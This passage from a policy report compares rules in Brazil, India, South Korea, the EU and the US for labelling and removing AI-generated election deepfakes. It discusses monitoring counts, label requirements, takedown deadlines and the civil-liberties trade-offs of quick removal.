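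Even so, most of the AI posts that monitors found had no label. *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the fact-checking organisation Lupa counted 1,423 AI-made election posts between 16 August and 24 October, 54% of them unlabelled. *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (Meio News, 2026) reports an earlier count that found labels on 371 of 920 items, about 40%, and identified 554 deepfakes in the first 40 days of the campaign. The two counts may overlap.

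Lupa's labelling rate of 46% for posts in Brazil is higher than the 27% that the Wesleyan group found for American AI ads. But the two rates are hard to compare, because Lupa counted posts, Wesleyan counted ads, and many of the American ads needed no label. If labels in Brazil worked as they did in Wittenberg's experiments, and labelled and unlabelled posts got equal numbers of views, 46% coverage would lower belief by an average of 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations across all the posts.

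Monitors also can't see every message, and the resolution exempts those sent privately or in restricted groups, so a deepfake can circulate in family and neighbourhood chats without breaking the propaganda rules. People may trust it more there because it comes from someone they know.

### India

The Election Commission of India, which runs the country's national and state elections, has the most specific labelling rules of the four. In an advisory of 24 October 2025, two weeks before the state of Bihar began voting, it told parties to mark AI-altered campaign material as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". The label has to cover at least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio clip, and in videos it has to appear at the top of the screen, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI generated content in political campaigns* (2025).

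On a phone held upright, a full-width strip of that size would fit letters about twice as tall as California's minimum for outside groups. In a 30-second audio clip, the notice would take up the first three seconds, before the message has made an impression on listeners.

Parties can weaken the disclosure through their choice of label. They can pick "Digitally Enhanced", which doesn't mention AI and sounds like an improvement. A campaign that has invented a rival's speech therefore has an incentive to choose the least informative label.

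The Election Commission of India's advisory also forbids content that misrepresents someone's identity, appearance or voice without consent in a way that misleads voters. Parties must remove such material from their official channels within three hours of being told about it, and must name the creator of any AI-generated item in its caption or metadata. They must also keep records of who created each item and when, which the Commission can inspect, according to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign*. The three-hour limit dates from May 2024, when the Commission acted on directions from the Delhi High Court during the national election. The Commission added a labelling instruction in January 2025.

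The Indian government also regulates platforms, because supporters and anonymous accounts are harder to reach through parties. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had to remove content within three hours of a request from the authorities, down from 36, and put permanent labels on synthetic material, according to the German broadcaster DW. The companies had ten days to prepare, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026).

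The 2026 elections in Assam, Kerala, Puducherry, Tamil Nadu and West Bengal were the first large test of India's rules. Between 15 March and 19 April, officials acted on more than 11,000 posts and links, about 300 a day (Election Commission of India, 2026). Tamil Nadu and West Bengal had not yet voted by 19 April (ThePrint, *Assembly polls*, 2026).

The figure covers breaches of the campaign code of conduct, threats to public order and "false narratives against polling process or machinery" as well as AI content, so it could include only a few deepfakes or consist mostly of them. It also combines posts that officials removed, posts over which they opened police cases and posts they answered with clarifications and rebuttals. Of these responses, only the rebuttals tell people who have already seen a falsehood that it was false.

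### Removing a fake or punishing it later

| System | Who can get a deepfake taken down | Time limit | Whether a label makes a realistic deepfake of a candidate lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, Article 50 | National authorities, which mainly impose fines | None set | Yes, under Article 50 |
| South Korea | National Election Commission | Without delay after a request | Only until 90 days before the vote |
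| Brazil | Platforms or electoral judges | Immediately | No, if it is campaign propaganda |
| India | Election Commission and other authorities | Three hours after notice | Not if it misleads voters and the person hasn't consented |

Removing a deepfake quickly prevents more false belief if somebody notices it early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate at which people watch a deepfake halves every 12 hours. If officials report it after six hours and the platform deletes it three hours later, removal prevents about 59% of the views the video would otherwise have had. If the platform took the full 36 hours allowed under India's old limit, removal would prevent about 9%. But if officials take two days to find the video, even a three-hour limit prevents only about 5%.

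Deleting a deepfake also does not help people who have already watched it. A Korean voter who sees a fake confession before it is deleted may never learn that it was fake. A label would have warned her, and a warning can undo part of the video's influence. Authorities could combine deletion with a warning by having the platform notify everyone who saw the deepfake, since it usually knows which accounts those were.

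The main objection to quick removal is the power it gives officials. Few of the Korean Commission's requests lead to a criminal complaint, so judges rarely examine whether a deleted post was deceptive. India's Election Commission organises the voting and also acts against "false narratives" about the voting process, so it judges criticism of itself. Brazil leaves disputed cases to judges, who split four to three on whether the year's best-known avatar was unlawful. A platform with three hours to decide has a strong reason to delete anything doubtful, including satire.

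American courts would probably reject most of these rules. A ban like Brazil's, which covers even labelled deepfakes of consenting people, would be harder to justify under strict scrutiny than the state laws judges have already struck down. A court order like New York's is closer to what the First Amendment may allow, because a judge hears the case before anyone has to take the ad down.

### What the records leave out

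The official figures from South Korea, Brazil and India count posts, requests and decisions, but do not measure what voters believed. A rising count could mean better enforcement, more deepfakes or both. It is unclear whether anyone has tested these countries' labels on their own voters.

The closest thing to a test in Europe is the German experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, but they ran it more than a year before the disclosure requirement began and used still images. A party's own notice on a video could work better or worse.

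India's label would be the easiest to test, because the advisory specifies both the wording and the minimum size. Researchers could show voters the same deepfake with each of the three phrases and measure how many still believed it. They could do this in several languages, since "Digitally Enhanced" may be more or less informative in Tamil than in English. To test a removal rule, researchers would need platforms to disclose how many people watched each video before it was deleted, and would then need to ask some of those viewers what they still thought had happened.
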